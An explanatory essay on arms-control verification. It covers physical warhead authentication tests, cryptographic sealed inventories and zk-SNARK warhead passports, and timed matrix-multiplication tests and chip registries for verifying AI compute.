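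Hecla and Danagoulian call the scheme zero-knowledge, but that seems to overstate what it hides. To hide the pit's isotopes, the host adds an extra piece of plutonium to the mask. Suppose the pit and mask together are 5 cm thick and 93 percent plutonium-239, and the extra piece is 2 cm thick and 41 percent. The average over all 7 cm is about 78 percent. If the pit and mask were 70 percent and the extra piece 98 percent, the average would be the same. The inspector can't tell these cases apart but can conclude that the pit is somewhere between 70 and 93 percent. A thicker extra piece would widen the range.

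Engel and Danagoulian (2019) tried a simpler design in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. They replaced the shaped mask with a flat filter known only to the host, and used a single non-imaging detector. Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The reference was a cylinder with 27 mm of molybdenum and 3 mm of tungsten, and each measurement took about five minutes.

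Cylinders with 50 or 90 percent tungsten failed immediately. The researchers also made a square block with the same layers as the reference. With the beam hitting it from the front, the block was indistinguishable from the reference and passed (P = 0.42), but it failed when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. The genuine cylinder passed at all three angles.

Turning would not expose every fake. Hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii look alike from every side if they turn about their centres, so the inspector would also have to move the items off-centre. The half-tungsten fake was also cruder than one that replaces weapon-grade plutonium with reactor-grade, although simulations suggested that five-minute measurements could catch that swap too.

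### A weaker promise than zero knowledge

Engel and Danagoulian do not claim that their test is a zero-knowledge proof, because the inspector can estimate how much material the pit and filter contain together. That total is an upper limit for the pit, but it can be too high to be useful. They calculate that with 1.8 kg of plutonium in the filter, the pit's mass could be anywhere from zero to well above the critical mass, the amount that sustains a chain reaction.

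The MIT researchers call the approach physical cryptography because the filter disguises the signal before any instrument records it. It is meant to protect most, but not necessarily all, of the useful information.

In the marble game with an honest host, the inspector could have written down the result beforehand, but the inspector can't predict the 200 counts in the photon example because they depend on the warhead. An inspector who knows that the host's foils return between 2 and 10 percent of the photons can infer from the 200 counts that the warhead lets through at least 20 percent. The 2016 paper claimed that the test reveals neither the warhead's structure nor its composition, but a year later Vavrek and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, wrote that the photon test is not zero-knowledge.

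A single measurement might also leak information. An isotope has several resonances, and each gives an equation with the same two unknowns, the amounts of the isotope in the warhead and in the foil. With enough resonances, an inspector might be able to solve for both. To prevent this, the host can place plates of warhead material, in amounts only the host knows, in front of the warhead. The inspector could then work out only the combined amount in the warhead and the plates.

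Repeated measurements are a bigger problem. If the foil stays the same while the warhead turns, and the signal falls from 200 to 100, the inspector learns that the warhead lets through half as many photons in the second position. Lai, Uhlmann and colleagues note in *Single pixel X-ray Transform and Related Inverse Problems* (2021) that a complete set of readings from different positions, without a foil, determines an object uniquely. This helps catch fakes, since no different object could match the warhead in every reading, but it also means that enough readings could reveal the design. Their reconstructions worked well for objects that absorb little but could fail for dense ones, so a warhead may be harder to reconstruct.

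Fichtlscherer and colleagues reconstructed spheres with up to three layers from 1,030 simulated readings with 1 percent noise. They assumed that the object was perfectly round with a known centre and left out the encrypting foil, so a real inspector would have a harder job. Still, measuring about 340 warheads of the same design at three orientations each would provide that many readings.

Both the photon and neutron versions can therefore use a new foil or filter for each orientation, which adds an unknown to every reading. This may only slow the leak, because if the host always chooses foils at random from the same range, their effects average out over hundreds of readings. The inspector could then still learn which orientations let more radiation through.

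### Ten copies and a screwdriver

Somebody could still tamper with the detectors' electronics, even though, as Danagoulian told Murphy, "you can't hack the laws of nature." Engel and Danagoulian suggest the precaution described earlier, in which the inspector supplies n copies of the equipment and the host dismantles all but two. The two sides then use the remaining copies interchangeably.

Suppose the inspector rigs r copies and the host leaves k intact, chosen at random. If the host always recognises a rigged copy when it takes one apart, the chance that it finds none is

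C(k, r) / C(n, r)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For ten copies with two left intact, the formula gives the earlier figures of about 2 percent if two are rigged and 20 percent if only one is. To reduce the 20 percent to 2 percent, the inspector would have to supply 100 copies.

One rigged copy of the equipment matters less in the MIT test than in a test that measures the bare warhead, because the detector receives only the disguised signal. A hidden recorder might keep parts of the spectrum that the two sides had agreed to discard, but those parts would also be disguised.

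Dismantling copies protects the host, but the inspector needs other protection because the host could tamper with the surviving copies later. The two sides would have to seal those copies and agree on how to test them before and after each inspection. The host also supplies the filter, and could make it so thick that almost nothing reached the detector, so any two items would look alike. Engel and Danagoulian propose agreeing on a minimum count rate to prevent this.

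Taking equipment apart is more useful if its parts are simple, as on the analog board that Kowitt and colleagues built for the neutron test. The board counts neutrons only if they arrive within an agreed time window, and shows the total on a row of lights. The detector's raw electrical pulses, which carry the full spectrum, pass through 15 of the board's roughly 500 parts. The researchers built the board partly because a full spectrum contains so much data that it is hard to prove that nothing leaks.

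They tested the board at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with highly enriched uranium as the reference and depleted uranium as the fake. A low-enriched uranium foil of undisclosed thickness disguised the signal. Using counts from only two time windows, repeated measurements of the enriched uranium agreed with each other, while the depleted uranium gave a different result.

The paper acknowledges that an analog board can also contain a malicious part. It doesn't specify how much destructive testing would be enough or how to check the rest of the system, including the detector, power supply and neutron generator.

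### Princeton or MIT

| | Princeton comparison | MIT photon test | MIT neutron test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a genuine item shows the inspector | Flat counts with random noise | Spectrum of warhead and foil combined | Spectrum of pit and filter combined, or counts in two time windows |
| Sensitivity to isotopes | Weak in the fast-neutron image; a second measurement helps | Strong | Strong |
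| Equipment | Neutron generator and bubble detectors without electronics | Electron accelerator and germanium detectors | Pulsed neutron source, fast detector and timing electronics |
| Needs the warhead taken apart | No | No | Yes, in practice |
| Materials tested | Steel, aluminium and uranium | Depleted uranium and lead | Molybdenum, tungsten and uranium |

The Princeton method is the better choice for a host whose main concern is keeping its warhead design secret. The MIT methods are better against a host that can copy a warhead's shape but lacks the right material. A bluff by a state with no known arsenal is more likely to take this form. With either approach, the inspector needs a reference item known to be genuine.

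None of the methods is ready for a treaty. The photon test needs a large facility, but the latest neutron experiment used a compact generator, which might be easier to bring to an inspection site. Vavrek and colleagues wanted national weapons laboratories to try the photon method on classified designs, which a university can't do. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that preloaded, non-electronic detectors like Princeton's might eventually make the neutron test fully zero-knowledge.

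## Encrypted declarations of a weapons stockpile

A warhead test checks one object at a time. To check a whole stockpile, inspectors need a list of what the host has and where it keeps everything, but an attacker could use the same list to choose targets. Since 1990, researchers have proposed that the host hand over the complete list in sealed form and later open small parts of it when inspectors ask. The host would seal the list using commitments like the one that fixed the figure of 412 tanks without revealing it.

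### Garwin's tank lists

In 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating limits on tanks, aircraft and other conventional arms in Europe. The physicist Richard Garwin expected the treaty to cover about 60,000 items on each side. Counting them all at once would have required a huge number of inspectors and brought both militaries to a halt, and a count on a known date would have shown little about other days. Garwin (1990) recalled in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)* that some limits on American forces in Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War applied only at the end of each month, so personnel commonly flew out just before the deadline.

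Garwin proposed that each battalion send its headquarters a daily encrypted list of its equipment, with an identification number for every item, and that the headquarters pass the list to the other side. When inspectors chose a battalion, the host would give them the plain list and the key. They would encrypt the list and check that the result matched the encrypted version they already had. To protect the other lists, the host could mix in standard filler text before encrypting and then delete every other character afterward. Even someone with the key couldn't recover a list from the remaining characters, but inspectors could still use them to check a list that the host revealed. At 100 bytes per item, each side would send about 6 megabytes a day.

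The inspectors would then search the battalion's area and compare the tags on its equipment with the list. A single unlisted tank would show that the declaration was false. Without individual tags, inspectors would have to find 201 tanks to catch a battalion that had declared 200. If a tenth of a battalion's items were unlisted, the chance that the first 23 items found would all be on the list would be about 9 percent.

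In this check, inspectors start with an object and look for its record, so they can catch equipment that the host left off the list. A treaty cap requires this ability, although the inspectors still have to search in the right place.

### Sealing the inventory early

The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) applied the idea to nuclear weapons. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in 1994 to exchange detailed information on their warhead stockpiles, but Russia declined to discuss an American draft agreement in 1995 and showed no interest in another in 2000. Some official American estimates of the Russian stockpile were uncertain by up to 5,000 weapons in either direction.

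According to the report, governments would share detailed inventories only after they trusted each other, but they needed the inventories to build that trust. While they waited, they would lose the chance to confirm which weapons the other side had assembled or dismantled. A sealed inventory lets them start before that trust exists. It also makes the host decide whether to lie before it knows which records inspectors will ask to see.

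Each weapon would have its own record, containing the weapon's serial number, type, date of assembly, status and location, along with a long random string. The host would send either an encrypted copy or a hash of each record. The number of records would reveal the number of weapons, unless the host mixed in dummy records.

Hashes protect secrets better than encryption does. An encrypted record still contains the information, so a rival can store it and hope to obtain the key or break the code years later. A hash is too short to contain that information. In the report's example, a record has 2,048 bits, half of them random, and its hash has 160 bits. On average, 2^1888 different records share each hash. Any description of the warhead would produce the same hash if combined with a suitable random string, so a rival couldn't work out which description was true even with unlimited computing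 power.

But this also means that false records with the right hash always exist, and the host is bound only because it can't find them. The 2005 report, whose authors knew of no weakness in SHA-1, used that hash function as its example and estimated that finding two messages with the same hash would take about 2^80 attempts. Cryptographers announced a faster method that year, and in 2017 researchers published the first such pair. A host that could secretly make such pairs in 2005 could have prepared two versions of a record and later opened whichever suited it. Finding a false record to match an honest old commitment would take a much harder attack, but both sides would still want to reseal their inventories with a newer function well before anyone managed that.

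### One hash for a whole country

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) showed in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* how a state could commit to an inventory of all its nuclear sites with a single hash and still reveal the sites one at a time. Their example is North Korea, which might reasonably fear that the United States would use a full declaration as a target list if talks collapsed.

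They use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For example, a host with four sites, A, B, C and D, first hashes each site's record. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results together. The host needs to publish only this last hash, called the root.

To open site C later, the host reveals C's record, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector hashes C's record, combines the result with the hash of D and then with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. If the host had changed one character of C's record, the root would be different. The inspector learns nothing about the other sites as long as their records include random strings. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so opening one record out of a million takes about 20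 hashes.

Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map of North Korea, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, or roughly every mile, for a total of 151,200 points. Each point's coordinates determine its place in the tree. Most places contain a sealed statement that the point has no site, and the rest, perhaps 100 to 200, contain sealed site records. Opening any one point takes 18 hashes. North Korean diplomats could bring the root to the talks on a slip of paper, and it would commit them to an answer for every point on the map.

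The host can also open a site's record in stages. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates, its status and the hash of an inner layer. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The host might not open it until shortly before an inspection. The outer layer also contains a random number supplied by the inspectors, which shows that the host made the commitment after receiving that number.

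This design helps somewhat in checking that the declaration is complete. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it can name the coordinates, and North Korea has to decrypt its record for that point. If the record lists a site there, the inspectors can wait until its turn comes. If the record lists nothing, they can ask for a special inspection, and any warheads they find will prove that the declaration was false. The United States still needs a lead, and naming the place reveals what it suspects. The two sides would also need to limit the number of these requests, because an inspector who could ask about every point would learn the location of every declared site.

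The scheme works best if the weapons stay where they are. Philippe and colleagues assume that North Korea would agree not to move them between sites, and that satellites would watch for movements.

### A passport for every warhead

American and Russian warheads move because they need maintenance, new parts and eventually dismantling. In *Everything Counts* (2022), Pomper, Alberque and colleagues proposed tracking each one with a "warhead passport", a sealed record that grows throughout the warhead's life. The team demonstrated the system to 25 American officials and experts in December 2022, according to Brown's *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (2023). *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), by Perry and Zhukov, gives the cryptographic details.

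A passport has one row for each event. A sample passport from the demonstration, for an invented Russian cruise-missile warhead, has 27 rows covering less than five years. The warhead leaves its assembly plant by rail, spends a year at a central storage site, moves to an air base, has its short-lived parts removed and goes back for dismantling. Both countries already keep most of this information in their own inventory systems, DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia.

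Each row records the time, location and status of the warhead, the operation and the people responsible. It also lists the serial numbers of three components, including the tritium bottle and the battery, which need regular replacement. Two fields are for exceptional events. The last field contains the root of the previous row.

To seal a row, the host hashes each field together with its own secret random string. As with the sealed tank figure, the random strings prevent guessing, which would otherwise be easy for a field like an American warhead's status, which has only six possible values. The hashes form the bottom level of a small Merkle tree, and the host sends the root to its rival. Each row contains the previous row's root, so the rows form a chain. If the host altered an old row, that row's root would no longer match the one in the next row.

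The roots look like random numbers to the rival, which can't tell which of them belong to the same warhead. Perry and Zhukov write that this hides even the number of warheads. That seems true only if the host adds dummy records, because the system starts with a commitment to the record of every existing warhead. At the 2022 demonstration, William Moon, the head of the technical team, presented it as an advantage that the first exchange would reveal each side's total.

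### Proving that a sealed row follows the rules

A sealed row could contain nonsense, such as a record of a warhead crossing Russia in ten minutes. The host therefore attaches a zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a very short zero-knowledge proof that fits in a single message. The inspector only has to run a quick check on the proof, unlike Bob in the marble game, who has to make a random choice in every round.

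The two governments first agree on rules for how one row may follow another. Perry and Zhukov drew up sample rules with help from retired American officials who had worked on the two inventory systems. Under these rules, each row must be later than the one before, and a journey must take a plausible time for its route. After a handover to a Russian rail crew, the next operation must be a rail shipment. If a row records the replacement of a short-lived part, at least one of the serial numbers for such parts must change.

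Software then translates the rules, and the hashing itself, into millions of equations. The host must show that it knows values for the hidden fields that satisfy all of them. The proof system used here, Groth16, combines the equations into a single equation between polynomials and tests it at one secret point, because checking them one by one would be slow and would reveal the fields. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If one of the original equations is false, the two sides of the combined equation are different polynomials, and they will almost certainly disagree at a point drawn from a vastly larger set. Neither the host nor the party checking the proof knows the point. Both use disguised values that were calculated from it when the system was set up.

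### A service in Texas and a late train

Perry and Zhukov illustrate the system with an American warhead at the Pantex plant in Texas. Before servicing it, the United States marks it as inactive. This creates a new row, so the United States sends Russia the root and a proof, and Russia checks the proof and stores the root. When the work is finished, the United States adds a second row to record the maintenance and sends Russia another root and proof. Many updates about other warheads may arrive in between, and Russia can't tell that these two updates concern the same warhead.

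Later, Russia asks about the second row's operation and location. The United States reveals those two fields and the link to the previous row, with the hashes needed to recompute the root. Russia now knows that the row recorded maintenance at Pantex, in Texas, and which earlier root belongs to the same warhead. From the treaty rules, it can infer that the earlier row also gave the location as Pantex and the status as "inactive". The United States has therefore revealed two fields of a row that Russia didn't ask about, so before answering a question it needs to work out what else Russia could infer from the answer and the rules.

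In the second example, Russia sends a warhead by rail from Trekhgorny, in the Urals, to Komsomolsk-na-Amure in the Far East. The rules allow 72 to 80 hours for the trip, but a blizzard delays the train by 24 hours. Russia can't make an ordinary proof for the arrival row, because the row breaks a rule. Instead it marks the row as an exception, enters the reason and proves that it has done so. It also opens those two fields. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission. A host could abuse this procedure to get round any rule, so the inspector would want to track how often it was used and check the reasons given, which is easy for a blizzard.

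In both examples the host sends each update as soon as the event occurs. Moon expected a delay of 30 to 90 days, and Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) say in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* that the system should never report current information that could help a rival target warheads in transit. A sealed update contains no readable location, but its timing could still hint at the location if satellites saw only one convoy moving that day.

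Clues like this also help inspectors. Moon compared the questioning to the board game Battleship, because inspectors can ask about a row without revealing what they already know. If satellite images had shown a convoy arriving at one base and the opened row listed another, the host would have to explain the difference.

### The prototype

Perry and Zhukov built a working version and tested it on invented passports. The table gives averages from 92 tests with the Russian rules and 59 with the American ones.

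| | Russian rules | American rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equations to satisfy | 23.25 million | 23.27 million |
| Time to prepare the inputs | 4 min 24 s | 4 min 25 s |
| Time to make the proof | 32 min 49 s | 32 min 50 s |
| Size of the proof | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |
| Time to check the proof | 23.2 ms | 22.7 ms |

The inspector has little work to do. At 10,000 updates a day for 30 years, it would have to store about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. To make that many proofs, the host would need about 260 computers like the one in the test, running around the clock. A nuclear power could easily afford this, though it would presumably want its own secure machines rather than a rented cloud server like the one used in the test.

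Hashing takes up much of the half hour because the prototype uses both an American and a Russian hash function, and neither suits this kind of proof. Poseidon, a newer function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, would need less than a hundredth as many equations as the American one for the same step. But it isn't either government's standard, and the prototype uses two functions because each government might suspect the other's.

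### Where the cryptography could fail

The prototype hashes every piece of data with SHA-256, an American function, and with GOST R 34.11-94, an older Russian one, and joins the two results. Perry and Zhukov write that a weakness in one function therefore doesn't affect the system's overall security. This is true for altered records, because the host could only replace a sealed record with one that matches it under both functions.

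Joining the two hashes protects secrecy only if both functions hide their input, because the rival receives both hashes. If a rigged function copied a few characters of its input into its output, joining that output to a sound SHA-256 hash would not hide those characters. The secrecy of an American passport therefore depends partly on the Russian function, and vice versa. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate ways of combining hash functions that preserve every necessary property if at least one of the functions has it. The passport system would need a combination of this kind.

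The setup of the proof system is another weakness. Anyone who knew the secret point could make valid-looking proofs of false statements. If Russia had chosen the point alone, the United States would have no reason to believe Russian proofs. An inspector that controlled the setup might also try to rig it so that the host's proofs leaked information. Perry and Zhukov mention a "trusted setup" but don't explain how two rivals would carry one out. The usual solution is for each party to contribute its own random secret and then destroy it. Nobody can reconstruct the point unless every party cheats, so each government would only have to trust itself. Other proof systems need no such secret, but their proofs are much longer.

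The host must also keep one long-term key secret for decades, because it uses that key to generate all the random strings in its passports. A spy who stole the key could test guesses about what years of stored roots contained.

The published rules also don't appear to stop a host from writing two different rows that follow the same earlier one, although they compare each row with the one before it. The host could send its rival one row that places a warhead at base A and another that places it at base B, then later open whichever suited it. The inspector would notice only by seeing both rows opened and finding that they point to the same earlier row. Digital currencies have the same problem when someone tries to spend a coin twice. Zcash, which uses zk-SNARKs, solves it by having each payment publish a one-time code derived from the coin, so a second payment would repeat the code. Warhead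 passports could probably use a similar code for each row.

### A valid proof of a false record

Cryptographers know how to fix most of these problems. A more basic problem is that a passport can satisfy every rule and still describe a warhead that doesn't exist, because the proof shows only that the rows are consistent with each other. For example, the warheads in the prototype's tests were all fictional.

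Perry and Zhukov reply that both governments have strong reasons to keep accurate databases. A state that loses track of its warheads risks theft or unauthorised use, and a rival might use satellites and intercepted signals to expose false entries. They also argue that keeping a second, false database would be costly.

The first part of this argument is convincing but limited. The United States and Russia almost certainly try to keep accurate records for their own use, but a host could keep its true database and send its rival commitments made from a second, false one. Because the host knows the treaty rules, it could write software to fill the false database with rows that obey them. How difficult this would be depends on what the host was lying about.

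A host that left 100 real warheads out of its declaration to get round a treaty cap would still need guards, storage bunkers, specialised lifting equipment and fresh tritium for them. Moon said in 2022 that it would be hard to run a separate system for undeclared warheads without interfering with the declared one. In 2024, Pomper and colleagues proposed making this harder by putting sensors on the cranes, trucks, railcars and bunker doors that handle warheads and comparing the readings with the passports. A host with a secret stockpile would then need a second set of equipment that never came near the first. They concluded that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to secretly keep warheads outside the system for more than a short time.

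This seems plausible for a large stockpile, but much of the evidence comes from the team's experience at Russian storage sites, under a cooperation programme that ended in 2013. A determined state could build a small second system. Moon acknowledged that the passports would track only declared warheads and were not a complete verification system. The National Research Council similarly concluded in 2005 that inspectors could verify declared weapons at declared sites with high confidence, but that undeclared weapons were the largest challenge.

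A host might also invent 100 warheads to look stronger. Imaginary warheads don't need guards or tritium, and they can't be stolen. The host might want some visible traffic to match its records, but an empty container on a guarded train looks much like a full one. According to Moon, Russian crews don't open warhead containers during transport or storage, so perhaps only a few people would have to know the warheads were fake. The reply therefore has little force in this case. Sealed records are weakest as support for a claim to possess weapons, which is the kind of claim a rival would usually make when bargaining over a settlement.

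The reply also applies only to the United States and Russia, whose officials worked together on warhead security for two decades and know a good deal about each other's inventory systems. The same assurance would be hard to get from North Korea.

### From a random record to a real object

A host that declares warheads it doesn't have must still produce something when inspectors ask to see them. The National Research Council describes how such a visit could work. The inspectors choose a storage site, and the host freezes it, much as missile bases are frozen under New START. The inspectors then randomly select some of the site's sealed records. The host opens these records, and the inspectors check them against the hashes they already hold and ask to see the matching weapons. Each weapon or its container should have the serial number given in its record.

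Garwin's inspectors started with the objects and checked them against the records, which can expose undeclared items. Starting with the records and looking for the matching objects exposes declared items that don't exist. Inspectors can do both in the same visit, because any weapon in the bunker without a valid serial number is strong evidence of a violation.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missiles under New START. If 10 percent of a large stockpile's records are false, checking 22 at random gives a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. The same chance requires 45 checks if 5 percent are false and 230 if 1 percent are false.

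These figures assume that every warhead is equally likely to be chosen, which the passport system doesn't guarantee. An inspector who picks a random root is picking an event, so a warhead with 27 rows is nine times as likely to come up as one with three. A host could give its imaginary warheads short histories to make them less likely to be sampled. The inspector also can't tell which roots are the latest, so the host would have to show where the chosen warhead is now. A simple solution would be for the host to regularly seal a fresh list, with exactly one record per warhead, for inspectors to sample from.

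A matching serial number proves only that the host has a container with the right number on it. The host could fill its bunkers with numbered dummies, so inspectors would also need a physical test, like those Princeton and MIT have been developing, and a warhead they already accept as genuine.

Random checks also reveal some of what the seals were meant to hide, and small arsenals lose the most secrecy. If a state declares 1,000 warheads and 50 do not exist, inspectors can have a 90 percent chance of catching the false declaration by checking fewer than one in twenty. If it declares 50 and five do not exist, they need to check 18, more than a third of the arsenal, for the same chance. The state's rival would know where those 18 were until the state moved them.

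## AI chips and data centres: proving how much compute a party has

In AI, computing power, or compute, mostly means specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI systems. Compute is easier to demonstrate than a warhead, because a host can run its chips for inspectors without using them up but can't set off a warhead to show that it works. Inspectors can set a large calculation, time the answer and check that it is right. This is a good way to prove that a host has at least a stated amount of compute. Proving that it has no more is much harder, and some proposed methods depend on equipment that nobody has built yet.

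### A timed calculation

The natural task is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90 percent of the arithmetic in large language models, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). In the simplest version of the test, the inspector sends two matrices of fresh random numbers, A and B, and the host must return their product, C, before a deadline. The host can't prepare the answer in advance because it hasn't seen the numbers. The task also contains none of the host's data or software, so the answer reveals little except how fast the host is.

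If the matrices have n rows and n columns, each of the n² entries in C is a sum of n products, so the usual method takes about 2n³ operations. With n = 100,000, one product takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and 120,000 such products take 2.4 × 10²⁰. If the host finishes them in 600 seconds, its speed is at least

(2.4 × 10²⁰) / 600 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the host is using the equivalent of at least 400 H100s. It probably has more, since chips rarely run at their peak and spend some of the time moving data. The two sides also have to agree on the type of number, because chips multiply less precise numbers faster. Nvidia's older A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones, so the same score would imply about 1,300 A100s with 16-bit numbers or 640 with 8-bit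 ones.

Even at two bytes per entry, the 120,000 products would fill 2.4 petabytes, which is too much to send in ten minutes. The inspector can send a short random seed, from which both sides generate the same matrices. Before the deadline, the host sends only the root of a Merkle tree containing all its results, which commits it to every answer. The inspector then picks a few products at random and asks for those in full. If the host skipped a tenth of the work, checking 44 products gives a 99 percent chance of catching it. A host that skipped 1 percent would probably go undetected, but it would have exaggerated its speed by only 1 percent.

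### Freivalds' check

Repeating even one of these multiplications would be a lot of work for an inspector with an ordinary computer. In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check one with much less computation. The inspector picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, calculates B times r, and then multiplies A by the result. If C is correct, the final answer must equal C times r.

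Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host returns 51 instead of 50. If the inspector picks r = (1, 0), A(Br) and the host's matrix times r both equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error. If the inspector picks r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but the host's matrix times r is (22, 51), so the host fails the check.

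Any wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, it differs from AB in at least one entry. That error affects the comparison only if the matching entry of r is 1. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of that entry's two possible values, 0 or 1, can make the errors in the row cancel out. Five independent rounds reduce the probability to at most 1/32, as in the marble game, and 20 rounds reduce it to less than one in a million.

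Each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 6n² operations. For n = 100,000 that is 6 × 10¹⁰, about 33,000 times fewer than the host needed. The inspector must keep r secret until the host has committed to C, because a host that knew r could construct a wrong answer that passes. Chips round fractions, so the inspector must either allow for small errors or use small whole numbers, which the chips can multiply exactly.

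Monfared and colleagues tested timed matrix problems on a single H100, with n = 32,768 and five rounds of Freivalds' check. The chip took longer to answer while it was also running a language model, and larger models slowed it more. The test therefore measures spare capacity, and a host that wants full credit has to pause its other work. They also filled 60 GB of the chip's fast memory with random data and asked for calculations on it. The answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory, so an inspector could tell whether it had stayed on the chip.

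Monfared and colleagues describe these results as useful indicators but not cryptographic proof, and they haven't worked out how often the tests would be wrong. Still, commercial networks that pool computers from many owners already use the general approach. They send out random tasks with known answers and deadlines, and penalise computers that fail, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026).

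### Whose chips gave the answer

The test measures the compute that a host can access, which may belong to somebody else. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, renting 400 of them for ten minutes would cost $200. Buying them would cost about $12.5 million, based on the price of roughly $500,000 for 16 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

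Unannounced tests make this kind of bluff expensive. The host would have to rent the chips all year, for $10.5 million, unless a cloud company could supply 400 at a few minutes' notice.

At a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Developers with such access could train models and pass a timed test on chips they don't own. But a cloud company or its government could cut them off in a conflict, when a rival would most want to know how much computing power they had.

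A host that claims two data centres could also use one to run the tests for both. Testing both at once prevents this. If each site must perform 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations and the host has only the 400 chips in the example, it would need 1,200 seconds to do the work of both and would miss the deadline. Two allies could share a cluster in the same way, so an inspector would want to test every party at the same time.

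Monfared and colleagues suggest using tiny rounding differences to identify the model of chip that did the work. This could expose a host that falsely claims to use H100s, but it can't distinguish the host's H100s from identical ones elsewhere. The most direct way to rule out chips elsewhere is for inspectors to visit the site and cut its outside connections for ten minutes. As long as they haven't missed a cable, the answer must then come from the chips inside.

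Even then, the test shows neither how long the host could keep up that speed nor how skilled its AI systems are.

### Faster ways to multiply

Converting a number of operations into a number of chips assumes that the host multiplies matrices in the usual way. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a faster method that splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying it at three levels, to blocks within blocks, reduces the multiplications to (7/8)³, or about 67 percent, of the usual number, but requires some extra additions. A host using it this way could appear up to 50 percent faster than it is.

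Theorists have found methods that save far more on extremely large matrices. The number of operations grows as a power of the matrix size n, and theorists compare methods by the exponent, which is 3 for the usual method. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) gives the lowest exponent known at the time as about 2.3713. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

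For n = 100,000, n^(9/4) is about 1.8 × 10¹¹, some 11,000 times less than 2n³. That would ruin the test if it were the real cost. But the exponent only describes how the cost grows, and it leaves out a constant multiplier, c. A method that takes about c·n^(9/4) operations beats the usual one only if

c·n^(9/4) < 2n³, which means c < 2n^(3/4)

For n = 100,000, c would have to be below about 11,000, and for n = 1,000, below about 360. Earlier record-setting methods had constants too large for practical use, and the new exponent alone is no reason to expect a small constant. The discovery therefore probably doesn't matter at practical sizes. A cautious inspector can assign more products of a smaller size, where fast methods gain less.

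A host that did have a much faster method could probably also use it to speed up its AI work. The method would mislead an inspector who was counting chips, but it would be much less misleading to one who wanted to know how much the host could compute.

### Counting every chip

A host that scores 4 × 10¹⁷ may have twice as many chips switched off in another building. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium that went into a plant with what came out. The nearest equivalent for chips is to start at the few factories that make them. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre.

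Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China in general. Smaller companies and unknown owners hold the other 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, but that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, enough for 2,500 clusters of 400 chips each.

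Even when Epoch AI knows who owns a chip, it often doesn't know where the chip is. The data centres it has located house only about 15 percent of the total.

Nvidia has the same difficulty with its own products. It sells chips to companies that build them into computers, which may change hands several times. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate hearing that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips in them, and called the supply chain "very complicated" (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He said the diversion happens somewhere around "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

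Huang also described Nvidia's attempts to check shipments to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before being installed, and Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Nvidia then stopped selling to it. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that Nvidia had followed the export rules. The testimony is good evidence that sales records have gaps, because a seller has little reason to admit to them, but it doesn't show how many chips are missing.

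### Checking where the chips are

Most proposals for closing these gaps start with a registry, which would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, much as New START's database listed missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, and seven of them include a registry. Someone would then have to check the entries, as with missiles.

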